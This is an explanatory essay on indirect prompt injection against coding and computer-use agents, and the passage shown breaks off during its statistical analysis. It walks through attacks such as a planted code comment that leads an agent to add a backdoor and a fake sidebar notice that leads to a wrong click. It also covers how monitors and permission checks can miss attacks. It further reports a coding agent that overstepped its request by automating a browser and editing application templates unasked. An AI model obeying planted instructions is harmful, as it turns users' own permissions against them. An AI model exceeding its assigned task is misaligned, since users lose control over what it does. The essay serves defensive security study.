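# Why prompt injection risk differs between coding agents and computer-use agents

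## Prompt injection, the two kinds of agent, and how success is counted

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts an instruction in text the model will read, and the model acts on it. The name dates from 2022. In the early cases, the attacker was usually the user, trying to get a chatbot to break its rules. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described another route and named it indirect prompt injection. A third party plants the instruction in a web page, an email or a code repository, and an AI system reads it while doing an ordinary task for its user, who may never see the attack. From here on, "prompt injection" means this indirect kind.

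Prompt injection matters most for AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text. Attack success rates can differ greatly between coding agents and computer-use agents. For one model, the rates published in February 2026 were 0% in coding and 78.6% in graphical computer use. Interpreting these rates is easier with some knowledge of how the agents work and what the percentages count.

### The agent loop

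An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that feeds the model observations and carries out its actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

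The risk starts when the harness appends tool results to the model's input. After a few rounds, the model is reading one long sequence that contains the developer's rules, the user's request and the tool results, including text written by strangers. The harness labels each piece. In OpenAI's interface, for example, every message has a role, and the roles rank from "system" at the top through "developer" and "user" to "assistant". A role indicates how much weight the model should give a message, but it doesn't stop the model from acting on text that arrived as data.

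Older software can keep commands separate from data. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a website form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by passing the command and the user's input separately, so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models offer no such fix, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Developers can train a model to prioritize the user's instructions, mark outside text as data, or try to detect attacks. In his view, these measures try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks, and prompt injection may never be eliminated as completely as SQL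 injection can be.

All kinds of agent share this weakness. It makes the attack possible against both coding and computer-use agents, so it can't explain why one would be safer than the other.

### Two injections, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in an open-source project. The model asks to see a source file, and the harness opens it and appends the contents to the prompt. The file includes a comment that an outsider contributed weeks earlier, which looks like a maintenance note and asks for an additional code change. The model should treat the comment as material to work on. If it instead treats the comment as part of its assignment, it fixes the test and also adds the requested change, which opens a hidden way into the program. The harness saves the file, and the model correctly tells the developer that the test now passes.

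Suppose an office worker asks a computer-use agent to work through a queue of booking requests on a website. The harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model responds with an action, such as a left click at specific pixel coordinates. The harness performs the click and takes another screenshot. This one shows a sidebar where outsiders can post, and an attacker has posted a message that looks like a notice from the site to whoever is handling the queue. The model receives the message in the same image as the buttons and bookings. If it mistakes the message for part of its task, its next click approves a request that the worker would have rejected. The attacker needs no malicious code because the worker's account already has permission to approve requests.

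Both examples follow the pattern of the scenarios in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), for which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran a public competition in attacking agents. The text was planted in comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed code changes in the coding scenarios, and in places like sidebars and advertisements in the computer-use scenarios. Users tend to read an agent's final reply and skip the log of its actions, so in most scenarios an attack counted as a success only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final reply gave no sign of it.

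### What each kind of agent sees and does

Published tests cover two related kinds of agent besides coding and computer-use agents. The four kinds differ in what input the model receives and which actions the harness carries out for it.

| Kind of agent | What it observes | What it can do | Where an attacker might write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Files and the output of commands, mostly as text | Edit files, run commands | Code comments, configuration files, proposed changes |
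| Tool-use agent | Text returned by named functions | Call those functions, such as "send email" | The body of an email, a product review |
| Computer-use agent | Usually screenshots of a desktop | Click, drag, type, scroll | Anything that appears on the screen |
| Browser agent | Screenshots of web pages, often their text and structure too | Open pages, click, fill in forms | Any page the agent visits |

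A browser agent is a computer-use agent confined to the web, but it can read more of a page than a screenshot shows. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Browser use tool*, describes a function that returns a page's elements as a text outline, optionally including those outside the visible area. The model can therefore receive text that no human visitor would notice. Greshake and colleagues had already found this with the Bing chatbot in Microsoft's Edge browser, which picked up instructions on the page that were invisible to the user.

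Coding agents and computer-use agents overlap a good deal in products. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation, which covers control of whole desktops, Claude models typically use a command line and a text editor alongside the mouse and keyboard, which lets them edit code and run commands as well as click.

Coding agents have moved the other way, sometimes without being asked. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, describes giving a coding agent a screenshot of an unwanted scrollbar and a one-line request to look for the cause, then returning later to find it opening browser windows on the machine. Nobody had told the agent to automate a browser. It had no ready-made tool for taking browser screenshots, so it wrote test pages, opened them in Safari, looked up the window's number and captured the window with a system command. To reach a dialog box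 that opens only with a click or a keyboard shortcut, it edited the application's templates so that the page would trigger the shortcut itself.

Companies are also deliberately combining the two kinds of agent. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced that the coding agent could now see, click and type in any application on the user's computer, and that its app had a built-in browser. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes a similar addition to another agent product. Because a product sold as a coding agent may also do computer-use tasks, the "coding" and "computer use" rows in a table of results are best read as kinds of test environment.

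### Attempts and scenarios

The usual measure in these tests is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the agent to carry out the attacker's goal. Testers set up scenarios, each with a user task, a place where the attacker can write and a harmful action that counts as success. They then make many attempts at each scenario and commonly calculate the rate in one of two ways. The attempt-level rate divides successful attempts by all attempts. The scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios that the attacker broke at least once within a stated number of attempts.

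Attempt-level and scenario-level success rates can rank two agents in opposite orders. Suppose a test has ten scenarios, with 100 attempts at each. Against agent A, 12 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over six scenarios. Against agent B, 90 succeed, all in the same scenario. Agent A looks much safer by the attempt-level rate, at 1.2% compared with 9% for B, but B looks much safer by the scenario-level rate, at 10% compared with 60% for A.

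Repeated attempts account for much of the scenario-level figure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a 1% chance per attempt becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success in 90 attempts. The paper is about jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules, but the same arithmetic applies to prompt injection. It also notes that real attempts need not be independent and that some targets are harder than others.

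Real test results illustrate the second caveat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a coding test with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each. With extended thinking on and no safeguards (protections outside the model, such as filters that flag injected text), 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally weak, the formula would predict about 27, so the successes must have been concentrated in some scenarios. The attempt-level average doesn't show this concentration, and the scenario-level count shows only part of it, because a scenario counts as broken whether one of its 200 attempts succeeds or fifty do.

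The two rates measure different things, and neither is the correct one. The attempt-level rate measures how often a typical attempt succeeds, and it falls if attackers send many weak ones. The scenario-level rate is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve, but it can only rise with more attempts, so it means little without the number allowed. In the Opus 5 document, that number is 200 per scenario for coding and computer use but 10 for the browser. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which is also about jailbreaks, compares this sort of mismatch to a drug trial that measures survival at two years for the new treatment but three years for the old one, a flaw that a large sample wouldn't fix.

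Testers also differ on what they count as an attempt. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, participants could try an attack and look at the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. After the organisers removed duplicates, there were 271,588 tries, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. They divided successes by tries, which gives an overall success rate of 3.2%, whereas dividing by submissions would have given 12.8%.

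Success is easier to judge for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, because a program can often check whether the email was sent or the file changed. The competition's judging relied partly on such checks, and so does Anthropic's browser test. A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. Nguyen and colleagues found that one family of jailbreaks succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% of the time when another language model graded the content.

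### Exposure, obedience and harm

The risk to a user depends on how often the agent comes across planted text, how often it obeys that text, and how much damage follows when it does. Most published figures measure only how often the agent obeys, which is just one part of the risk even when it is counted well.

This is deliberate, because a test in which the agent rarely met an attack would waste most of its runs. Anthropic therefore chose browser environments in which the agent always views the planted text. Test attackers get other advantages too. In the competition, they could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which harmful action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues present their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not as the frequency of real-world attacks. In Anthropic's tests, the attacker can practise on the same scenarios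 used for scoring and gets many tries. A real attacker would usually have to guess at the set-up and risk detection with every failure.

Comparing agents only by the share of attacks that succeed can rank their risk in the wrong order, because it leaves out how often each agent encounters planted text. Suppose one agent encounters it in one task out of 10,000 and obeys it 10% of the time, while another encounters it in one task out of 100 and obeys it 1% of the time. The second agent is ten times as hard to fool, but attackers will take it over ten times as often. Success rates don't show whether browser agents and coding agents differ in this way, but there is some reason to suspect they do. OpenAI, writing about its Atlas browser, describes the places where such an agent may encounter untrusted instructions as effectively unbounded, from calendar invitations and shared documents to forums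 and arbitrary web pages. A coding agent that stays inside a company's private repository probably reads much less text written by strangers, though reading public bug reports would expose it to more.

Harm depends on what the agent has permission to do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to an outside party. A developer can secure the sink even if the attacker can still influence the agent. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, a separate check either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission. If an injection has fooled the model, a test that looked only at the model's behaviour would count the attack as a success, even when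 the check stopped the data from being sent.

For an agent without such limits, David C suggests assuming the worst case, that an attacker can do anything they could do with direct access to the same tools. In a browser where the user has logged in, that can include sending money or forwarding private email. For a coding agent, it can be anything the user could do from a command line, which is why Willison resolved to restrict the agent after the scrollbar episode.

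## Reasons to expect the environment to matter

Coding agents and computer-use agents can run on the same model, and both read outsiders' text in the same input as their instructions. Any difference in risk must therefore come from their surroundings, or from how developers trained the model for those surroundings. Six such differences are plausible. Some affect how often an agent encounters an attack or how much harm the attack does. Others affect how often the agent obeys the planted instructions, and only those can explain a gap between the two kinds of agent in a test where the agent always sees the planted text and no safeguards are running.

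### Who can write to what the agent reads

An attacker needs somewhere to put an instruction, and the web offers many places where that is easy. Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, describe attackers who put the instruction on their own shop page in an online marketplace, or send it in an email or chat message, and wait for an agent to read it. These attackers don't break into any platform, and they don't need to know who the user is or what the task will be. One planted page can also affect many agents, as *AgentCanary* (2026) notes, because every agent that later opens it reads the same text.

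A coding agent often works somewhere that is harder for attackers to reach. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, rank attackers by access. The weakest can post bug reports, comments and proposed changes, or publish documentation, but can't get into a private repository. A stronger attacker publishes something that developers install, such as a tool or a skill file (instructions that a coding agent loads to learn how to do a task). Of the four products whose add-ons Maloyan and Namiot compared, only GitHub Copilot had a marketplace review. Attackers can also use dependencies, the outside packages a project relies on, because an agent may read their documentation and configuration files.

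Browser agents and other computer-use agents should therefore meet more attacks than a coding agent that stays in a private repository. Testing this would require counting the outside items that agents read during ordinary work and how many of them contain an attack. For the web, a crawl by Khodayari and colleagues found 15,300 injections in 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one for every 78,000 (cited in Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026, *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*). But agents don't open pages at random, and comparing the two kinds of agent would also require matching figures for bug reports, packages and skill files.

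### Labelled text or a picture

A coding agent receives a file as text labelled as a tool result. A screenshot is labelled the same way, but its label covers everything in the image, including the application's buttons, a stranger's comment and the advertisement beside it. A computer-use agent needs the buttons and menus to work out what to do next, so according to Seip and colleagues, it becomes useless if it distrusts the whole screen and is unsafe if it doesn't.

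In the Microsoft threat analysis *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) point out that an instruction in an image can bypass a text-only filter. They also found that the agents they studied poorly tracked where each piece of content came from.

Separating trusted from untrusted content automatically is difficult. In a test by Seip and colleagues using Qwen3.8-27B, an earlier masking method left 44.1% of the untrusted free text exposed, while their own method exposed none. Their method hides the whole screen by default and reveals only the parts that fixed rules identify as trustworthy.

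Working from screenshots also gives an agent a second way to go wrong. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) splits each step into choosing an action and finding its target on the screen. In the paper's example, a shop owner asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. A sentence in the review could lead the model to paste the review into the Title field instead. Even if the model correctly chooses Description, a misleading advertisement could make it click coordinates inside Title. A coding agent is less open to the second error because it names the file it edits.

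If the form of the input matters, agents that work from screenshots should be the easiest to fool, and browser agents that also receive page text should fall between them and coding agents. The cleanest test would give one model the same task, planted instruction and permissions, with the content shown as text in some runs and as a screenshot in others. Similar attack success rates would suggest that screenshots don't cause the difference in risk.

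### What normal instructions look like

A planted instruction is more believable where real ones appear. Many software repositories have a rule file, such as AGENTS.md, that tells coding agents how to run the tests or format the code, and an agent that ignored it would do worse work. Maloyan and Namiot describe an attack in which the attacker puts a rule file in a repository, a developer copies and opens the repository, and the coding agent treats the file as trusted configuration.

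Computer-use agents have to handle routine interruptions, such as cookie notices that they must dismiss before they can use a page. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) put fake cookie notices inside advertising banners, which could lead their agent to a site the attacker controlled. The agent had written its whole plan before looking at the screen, so planted text couldn't give it a new one. The attack worked because the plan already included closing cookie notices.

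It's hard to say which kind of agent this should make more vulnerable, but differences within each setting are easier to predict. A request in a rule file should work better than the same request in a code comment, and a fake dialog should work better than a forum post. Researchers could test this by moving one request between such places and changing nothing else. If the success rate changes a lot, an average for "coding" or "computer use" depends heavily on where the testers put their attacks.

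### What the agent can do

A coding agent can delete a folder, upload a file or install a program with one typed command. A computer-use agent may need many clicks to do the same, but it often works in accounts where the user has already logged in. In the typical set-up that Jones and colleagues describe, the agent keeps the user's login cookies between tasks, so its clicks on a website are indistinguishable from the user's. A series of harmless-looking clicks can also give an attacker more power than any one of them would. Jones and colleagues used such a series to run their own code inside the isolated environment of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. OpenAI has since added protections.

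The number of steps an attack needs may affect how often it succeeds as well as how much harm it does. The model can detect a problem or make a mistake at each step, so an attack that needs thirty correct clicks has more chances to fail than one that needs a single click on "approve". Coding agents should therefore be more vulnerable to attacks that a single command can complete, and computer-use agents to attacks on the user's accounts. A fair test would compare attacks with the same number of steps in both settings, then vary that number.

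Permissions probably affect the amount of damage more than the kind of agent does. In a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Anthropic (2026) compares two environments in which the same model follows injected instructions. One is a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access, and the other gives the model broad access to files and stored credentials. Anthropic writes that the failure is identical in both but the consequences differ.

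A computer-use agent can have access to both a command line and the user's accounts. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* documents a screen-control feature in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code uses the screen only when more precise tools won't work. Screen control runs on the user's real desktop, whereas shell commands can run in a sandbox. If Claude asks to control a terminal application, the user sees a warning that allowing this is equivalent to giving Claude a command line.

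### How easily software can check an action

A typed command reveals much of what it will do, so software can inspect it before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one way to do this. The agent can read files freely, and it can edit files inside the project because the developer can review the edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a separate model that decides whether to block them. This model evaluates a chain of commands as a single action, and if the agent writes a script and runs it, the model evaluates what the script would do. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the text the tools returned, so an instruction planted in a file doesn't reach it directly.

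In Anthropic's tests, the check missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The design also leaves a gap for prompt injection. If planted text leads the agent to add a backdoor to a program, the change is an ordinary edit inside the project, and the developer has to catch it by reading the code carefully.

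Asking the user to approve every action isn't a strong alternative. Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic reports that people stop paying close attention when there are too many.

A click gives a checker much less information. The model sends a pair of coordinates, and as Foerster and colleagues note, the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site depending on what is under the pointer. A checker that interprets the screen to find out must also read the attacker's content. The visible screen can also be misleading. Jones and colleagues placed a button for entering a blog over a hidden form that triggered a simulated payment, and Operator clicked the button. The agent was trying to do what the user had asked, and there was no planted instruction for a filter to find.

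Another protection is to make the model write its full plan before it sees any outside content. This is harder for an agent that uses a screen than for one that has a few named functions, because the plan must allow for whatever the screen might show. Foerster and colleagues found that plans for text-based tool use averaged 4.9 function calls and 3.7 branches, while plans for computer use, under their method, averaged 41.1 calls and 39.7 branches.

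Browsers have some structure that whole desktops lack. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that limits an agent to websites relevant to its task. If a page contains an advertisement from an unrelated site, Chrome doesn't show the advertisement to the model. A second model, which sees information about each proposed action but no raw web content, can veto the action. Chrome began with a simpler version of the site limits. Foerster and colleagues point out that desktop clicks don't pass through an equivalent layer where software could intercept them.

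Desktop agents should therefore be the most vulnerable because their actions are the hardest to check, followed by browser agents and then coding agents. Difficulty of checking can't explain a gap that testers measured without safeguards. To test its effect, researchers could run the same attacks with and without checks and see whether the success rate falls further for coding agents when the checks block the same proportion of legitimate actions in each environment.

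The disadvantage may also shrink. Foerster and colleagues' planning method retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Choudhary and colleagues later built an agent that hid untrusted content from the parts of the system that choose actions and find targets, but still let that content supply limited information. The agent completed 53.55% of attempts at 400 web tasks, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent. Those runs contained no attacks, so they show only that strong restrictions need not ruin an agent's usefulness. The case for the agent's security rests on a formal argument that assumes the system correctly identifies all untrusted content.

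### How much safety training covered the setting

Developers may train models more thoroughly to resist prompt injection in some settings than in others. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it reported placing injections in simulated web content during training and rewarding the model for refusing to follow them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training one model to attack the company's browser agent, then training the browser agent to resist the attacks the first model found. Parker reports that Google used known attacks to train Gemini, the model behind Chrome's agent.

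All three accounts are about browsers, so training might leave browser agents safer than their environment would suggest. Coding and desktop agents may have received just as much training, but the accounts don't break it down by setting.

Outsiders can still look for indirect signs that training explains the gap. Training changes between model versions, while files and screens stay much the same. If a new model closes or reverses the gap on an unchanged test, training becomes a more likely explanation, although a general improvement in reading screenshots could have the same effect. A stronger sign would be a model that resists attacks on familiar kinds of web page but not similar attacks in an unfamiliar application.

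### Are browsers a special case?

Anthropic argues that browsers carry special risk because their attack surface is vast and because a browser agent can take many actions useful to an attacker, such as filling in forms and downloading files. Every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script could contain an instruction. In its submission to NIST, Anthropic calls the open web "an unusually adversarial environment" and gives this as a reason for first releasing its Chrome extension to only about a thousand users.

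The argument concerns exposure and harm. It doesn't imply that a browser agent is more likely to obey an instruction once it has read it, so a low success rate in a browser test wouldn't refute it. The point about actions also applies to coding agents, since an agent can do at least as much damage with a command line as with a browser.

There is a good case that coding agents are just as exposed, since many of them read bug reports, install packages and search the web. A sandbox reduces the damage they can do to the machine, but it doesn't remove hostile text from what they read. Anthropic likewise says in its guidance for Cowork, its agent for general office work, that isolation limits where Claude's code runs, but Claude can still read untrusted content and act through connected accounts.

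A successful attack on a coding agent can also spread. If the agent adds a hidden flaw to a popular package, everyone who installs the package also installs the flaw. Maloyan and Namiot describe attacks that copy themselves from one repository to another through proposed changes.

Some test results support this argument. Maloyan and Namiot, who ran no experiments of their own, cite a study of 314 attacks on coding tools through rule files and other outside material, which found success rates from 41% to 84%. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), attacks succeeded in seven of 30 cases against Codex and five of 30 against Claude Code. The planted text was in places such as emails and web pages as well as files, so these results show that attacks can succeed against products sold as coding agents, but they don't isolate the risk of reading code.

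### When the lower rate carries the greater risk

An agent's expected number of compromises is the number of outside items it reads multiplied by the chance that each one compromises it. In a hypothetical example, a browser agent reads 2,000 items written by outsiders in a month, each with a 0.05% chance of compromising it, which gives 2,000 × 0.0005 = 1 expected compromise. A coding agent reads 100 such items, each with a 0.5% chance, which gives 100 × 0.005 = 0.5. The browser agent's risk per item is one-tenth of the coding agent's, but its expected number of compromises is twice as high because it reads twenty times as many items. If the items are independent, the chance of at least one compromise is about 63% for the browser agent and 39% for the coding agent.

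These percentages are shares of all outside items, most of which would be harmless, whereas a published attack success rate counts only items that contain an attack. If 1% of the items were hostile in both settings, the attack success rates in the example would be 5% for the browser agent and 50% for the coding agent.

The amount of harm can reverse the order again. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the possible damage has grown with agents' capabilities and access. In the example, the coding agent has the higher expected damage if compromising it does more than twice as much damage as compromising the browser agent. That could easily be true if the coding agent can change software used by thousands of companies, but it's less likely if the agent works on a private project inside a sandbox.

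## The February 2026 comparison: 0% in coding, 78.6% in graphical computer use

The most quoted evidence that computer-use agents are easier to hijack than coding agents comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report of test results that Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic reports that, without safeguards, an automated attacker with 200 attempts at each scenario never succeeded in coding but succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios in graphical computer use. These results can't establish that working from a screen makes the model more likely to follow an attacker's instructions, mainly because Anthropic had just replaced the attacker in one of the tests and not in the other.

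### How Shade works

Both tests used Shade, an automated attacker from the AI security company Gray Swan. Shade is adaptive, meaning it revises its attacks after seeing how models respond. Anthropic warns that testing a model against a fixed list of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because the model may resist those attacks and still fall for new ones.

According to Anthropic, Shade combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight. In general, search means producing many variants of an attack and pursuing the promising ones. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacking system when it succeeds, which makes it more likely to produce similar attacks. People can contribute ideas that the automated process would miss. Gray Swan's *Close the AI Attack Surface* similarly describes Shade as a system that escalates and chains techniques together.

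A version of Shade trained for longer, or against models more like the target, should therefore find more weaknesses. A 0% result shows that one version failed, and a better-trained version might succeed on the same scenarios.

### The published results

Anthropic tested three models, each with standard thinking and with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons for longer before acting. The safeguards were mainly classifiers that look for injected instructions and alert the model. These are the attack success rates in coding:

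| Model | Thinking | No safeguards, 1 attempt | No safeguards, 200 attempts | Safeguards, 1 attempt | Safeguards, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Extended | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | Extended | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | Standard | 0.7% | 17.5% | 0.2% | 7.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Extended | 18.3% | 70.0% | 1.6% | 25.0% |
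| Sonnet 4.5 | Standard | 31.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% | 25.0% |

And these are the rates in graphical computer use, with the new attacker:

| Model | Thinking | No safeguards, 1 attempt | No safeguards, 200 attempts | Safeguards, 1 attempt | Safeguards, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Extended | 17.8% | 78.6% | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Standard | 20.0% | 85.7% | 10.0% | 64.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | Extended | 28.0% | 78.6% | 17.3% | 64.3% |
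| Opus 4.5 | Standard | 35.4% | 85.7% | 18.8% | 71.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Extended | 41.8% | 92.9% | 25.2% | 85.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Standard | 19.0% | 92.9% | 12.8% | 71.4% |

The 200-attempt columns give the percentage of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Every coding figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which fits 40 scenarios, and every computer-use figure is a multiple of one-fourteenth, which fits 14. Anthropic gives the same scenario counts in its later card for Opus 5. So 78.6% is 11 of 14 scenarios, and one scenario changes the computer-use rate by about seven percentage points. The 0% in coding means that none of the 8,000 attempts (40 scenarios × 200 attempts) succeeded.

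The 1-attempt columns appear to show the average success rate across all 200 attempts at every scenario. A single attempt at each of the 14 scenarios could not produce 17.8%, because each success would add about 7.1 percentage points. If the average covers all 2,800 computer-use attempts, 17.8% is about 500 successes.

The gap between coding and computer use varies widely by model. Against Sonnet 4.5 with standard thinking, single attack attempts succeeded more often in coding (31.6%) than in computer use (19.0%), which suggests that graphical interfaces don't make every model much easier to fool.

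### A new attacker for only one of the tests

The card for the previous model, Opus 4.5, explains much of the gap. Anthropic reported in it that Shade had failed completely against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking in computer use, even without safeguards. A test that every new model passes can't measure further progress, so the company promised stronger attacks. For the Opus 4.6 card, it worked with Gray Swan to get a stronger version of the computer-use test. It also ran Opus 4.6 against the original attacker, for consistency with its earlier results.

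The two cards together allow a comparison of three attackers. This table shows how many scenarios each one broke within 200 attempts, without safeguards:

| Model | Thinking | Coding attacker (of 40) | Original computer-use attacker (of 14) | Stronger computer-use attacker (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Extended | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Opus 4.5 | Extended | 4 | 0 | 11 |
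| Opus 4.5 | Standard | 7 | 4 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Extended | 28 | 12 | 13 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Standard | 35 | 12 | 13 |

When the attacker changed, the number of broken scenarios for Opus 4.5 with extended thinking rose from 0 to 11. This increase is as large as the difference between coding and computer use, but it occurred within computer use, in a model that had already been released.

If Anthropic had kept the original attacker, the headline figures for Opus 4.6 with extended thinking would have been 0% in both coding and computer use. With standard thinking, they would have been 0% in coding and 7.14% in computer use. That 7.14% represents a single scenario in which an attack succeeded, and 0.29% of computer-use attempts succeeded. One such scenario is very weak evidence of a difference, because if it had been equally likely to be any of the 54 scenarios, it would have been in the computer-use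 group 26% of the time.

For Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, the original attackers even produced the opposite ranking. They broke four coding scenarios and no computer-use scenarios.

Anthropic had less reason to replace the coding attacker, since it still succeeded in some scenarios against Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 was the first of these models against which it never succeeded. The February comparison therefore paired a coding test that had just become too easy for Opus 4.6 with a computer-use test that Anthropic had just made harder. Anthropic later upgraded the coding test too, explaining in the Opus 4.8 card that Shade "out of the box" couldn't find successful coding attacks against its latest models. Gray Swan therefore trained a stronger attacker against Opus 4.6 and other past models. Anthropic warns readers not to compare the new coding results with those in earlier cards.

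Opus 4.6's 0% in coding is still a real achievement. The same attacker succeeded in 28 of 40 scenarios against an older model, Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, so it could find attacks that worked.

Sonnet 4.5's results also allow a rough comparison of the attackers' strength. With extended thinking and no safeguards, the coding attacker succeeded in 18.3% of attempts, the original computer-use attacker in 14.2% and the stronger one in 41.8%. This suggests that the coding attacker was closer in strength to the original computer-use attacker. The comparison is imperfect because it assumes that Sonnet 4.5 was about equally resistant in both settings, and whether resistance differs between them is part of the question.

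The "stronger" attacker did worse than the original against Sonnet 4.5 with standard thinking, succeeding in 19.0% of attempts compared with 28.4%. When Sonnet 4.5 used extended thinking, the original attacker's success rate was half as high, while the stronger attacker's was more than twice as high. One possible reason is that the stronger attacker had specialised in models that were using extended thinking, though Anthropic doesn't say so.

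### It was not the same attack

Anthropic's test used different scenarios in the two settings, and the computer-use attacker had been upgraded separately. VentureBeat, however, presented the results as if testers had run one attack in both. Its article describes an attack that fails every time in a "constrained coding environment", then says the success rate climbs when "that same attack" is moved to a graphical system.

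The attackers may also have prepared differently. The February card describes the computer-use attacker as optimized against Claude but doesn't say how the coding attacker prepared. The Opus 5 card describes a coding attacker that practised on the test scenarios against earlier models before Anthropic used it on the newest ones, and a computer-use attacker that practised directly on the test cases. If the February tests worked the same way, the coding attacker had the harder task, because an attack that fools an older model may not work on its successor.

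Anthropic also cautions that, in the computer-use test, the agent could always discover the planted instructions and the scenario was simplified. The company expects attacks to succeed less often in real use, where tasks are more complex and attackers have fewer advantages. It makes no such statement about the coding test. If the coding agent sometimes finished its task without opening the file that contained the attack, some of its apparent resistance came from not seeing the attack.

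VentureBeat concluded that the strongest setting was narrow and constrained, while the weakest was broad and autonomous. But the tests didn't vary how broad or autonomous the agent's work was, and Anthropic had called the weakest setting simplified. The conclusion also fits poorly with the card's browser test, where a different attacker with fewer attempts succeeded far less often against Opus 4.6, even though the web is about as broad as an agent's setting can be.

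The coding result shows only that one attacker failed on 40 scenarios. A buyer who took the article at face value might wrongly conclude that a coding agent built on Opus 4.6 needed no protection from hostile text.

### What 14 scenarios can establish

Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between 0 of 40 and 11 of 14. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence intervals are 0% to 8.8% for coding and 49.2% to 95.3% for computer use. If the 11 broken scenarios were scattered at random among all 54, the chance of all 11 falling in the computer-use group would be about four in a billion.

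So the stronger attacker did break the computer-use scenarios often, and the problems with the comparison don't change that. Even the bottom of the interval is close to half, and Anthropic considered this model its most robust so far.

However, the calculation assumes the scenarios were randomly sampled from a larger set of similar ones, when testers designed or chose them. It also measures only the uncertainty from having few scenarios, not any difference in how well the two attackers had prepared.

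The 8,000 failed coding attempts are weaker evidence than 8,000 independent attempts would be. If they were independent and equally likely to succeed, the upper limit on the chance of success per attempt would be about 0.05%. But 200 attempts by one attacker at one scenario probably have a lot in common, and they provide little evidence about files or tasks that the test didn't include. For estimating how many coding scenarios could be broken, the relevant sample is still 40 scenarios.

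Smaller differences in the computer-use table are less certain. With safeguards and extended thinking, the attacker broke eight of 14 scenarios against Opus 4.6, which gives an interval of 28.9% to 82.3% for the success rate. VentureBeat's statement that persistent attackers get through more than half the time matches that result but is too precise a claim about computer use in general.

### Where the successes were concentrated

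Some scenarios must have been harder to break than others, given the 17.8% and 78.6% figures for Opus 4.6. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of a scenario surviving 200 attempts would be (1 − 0.178)^200, or about 10^−17, and 12 attempts would be enough to break about nine scenarios in ten. In the test, three scenarios survived all 200 attempts, so the successes must have been concentrated in the other 11.

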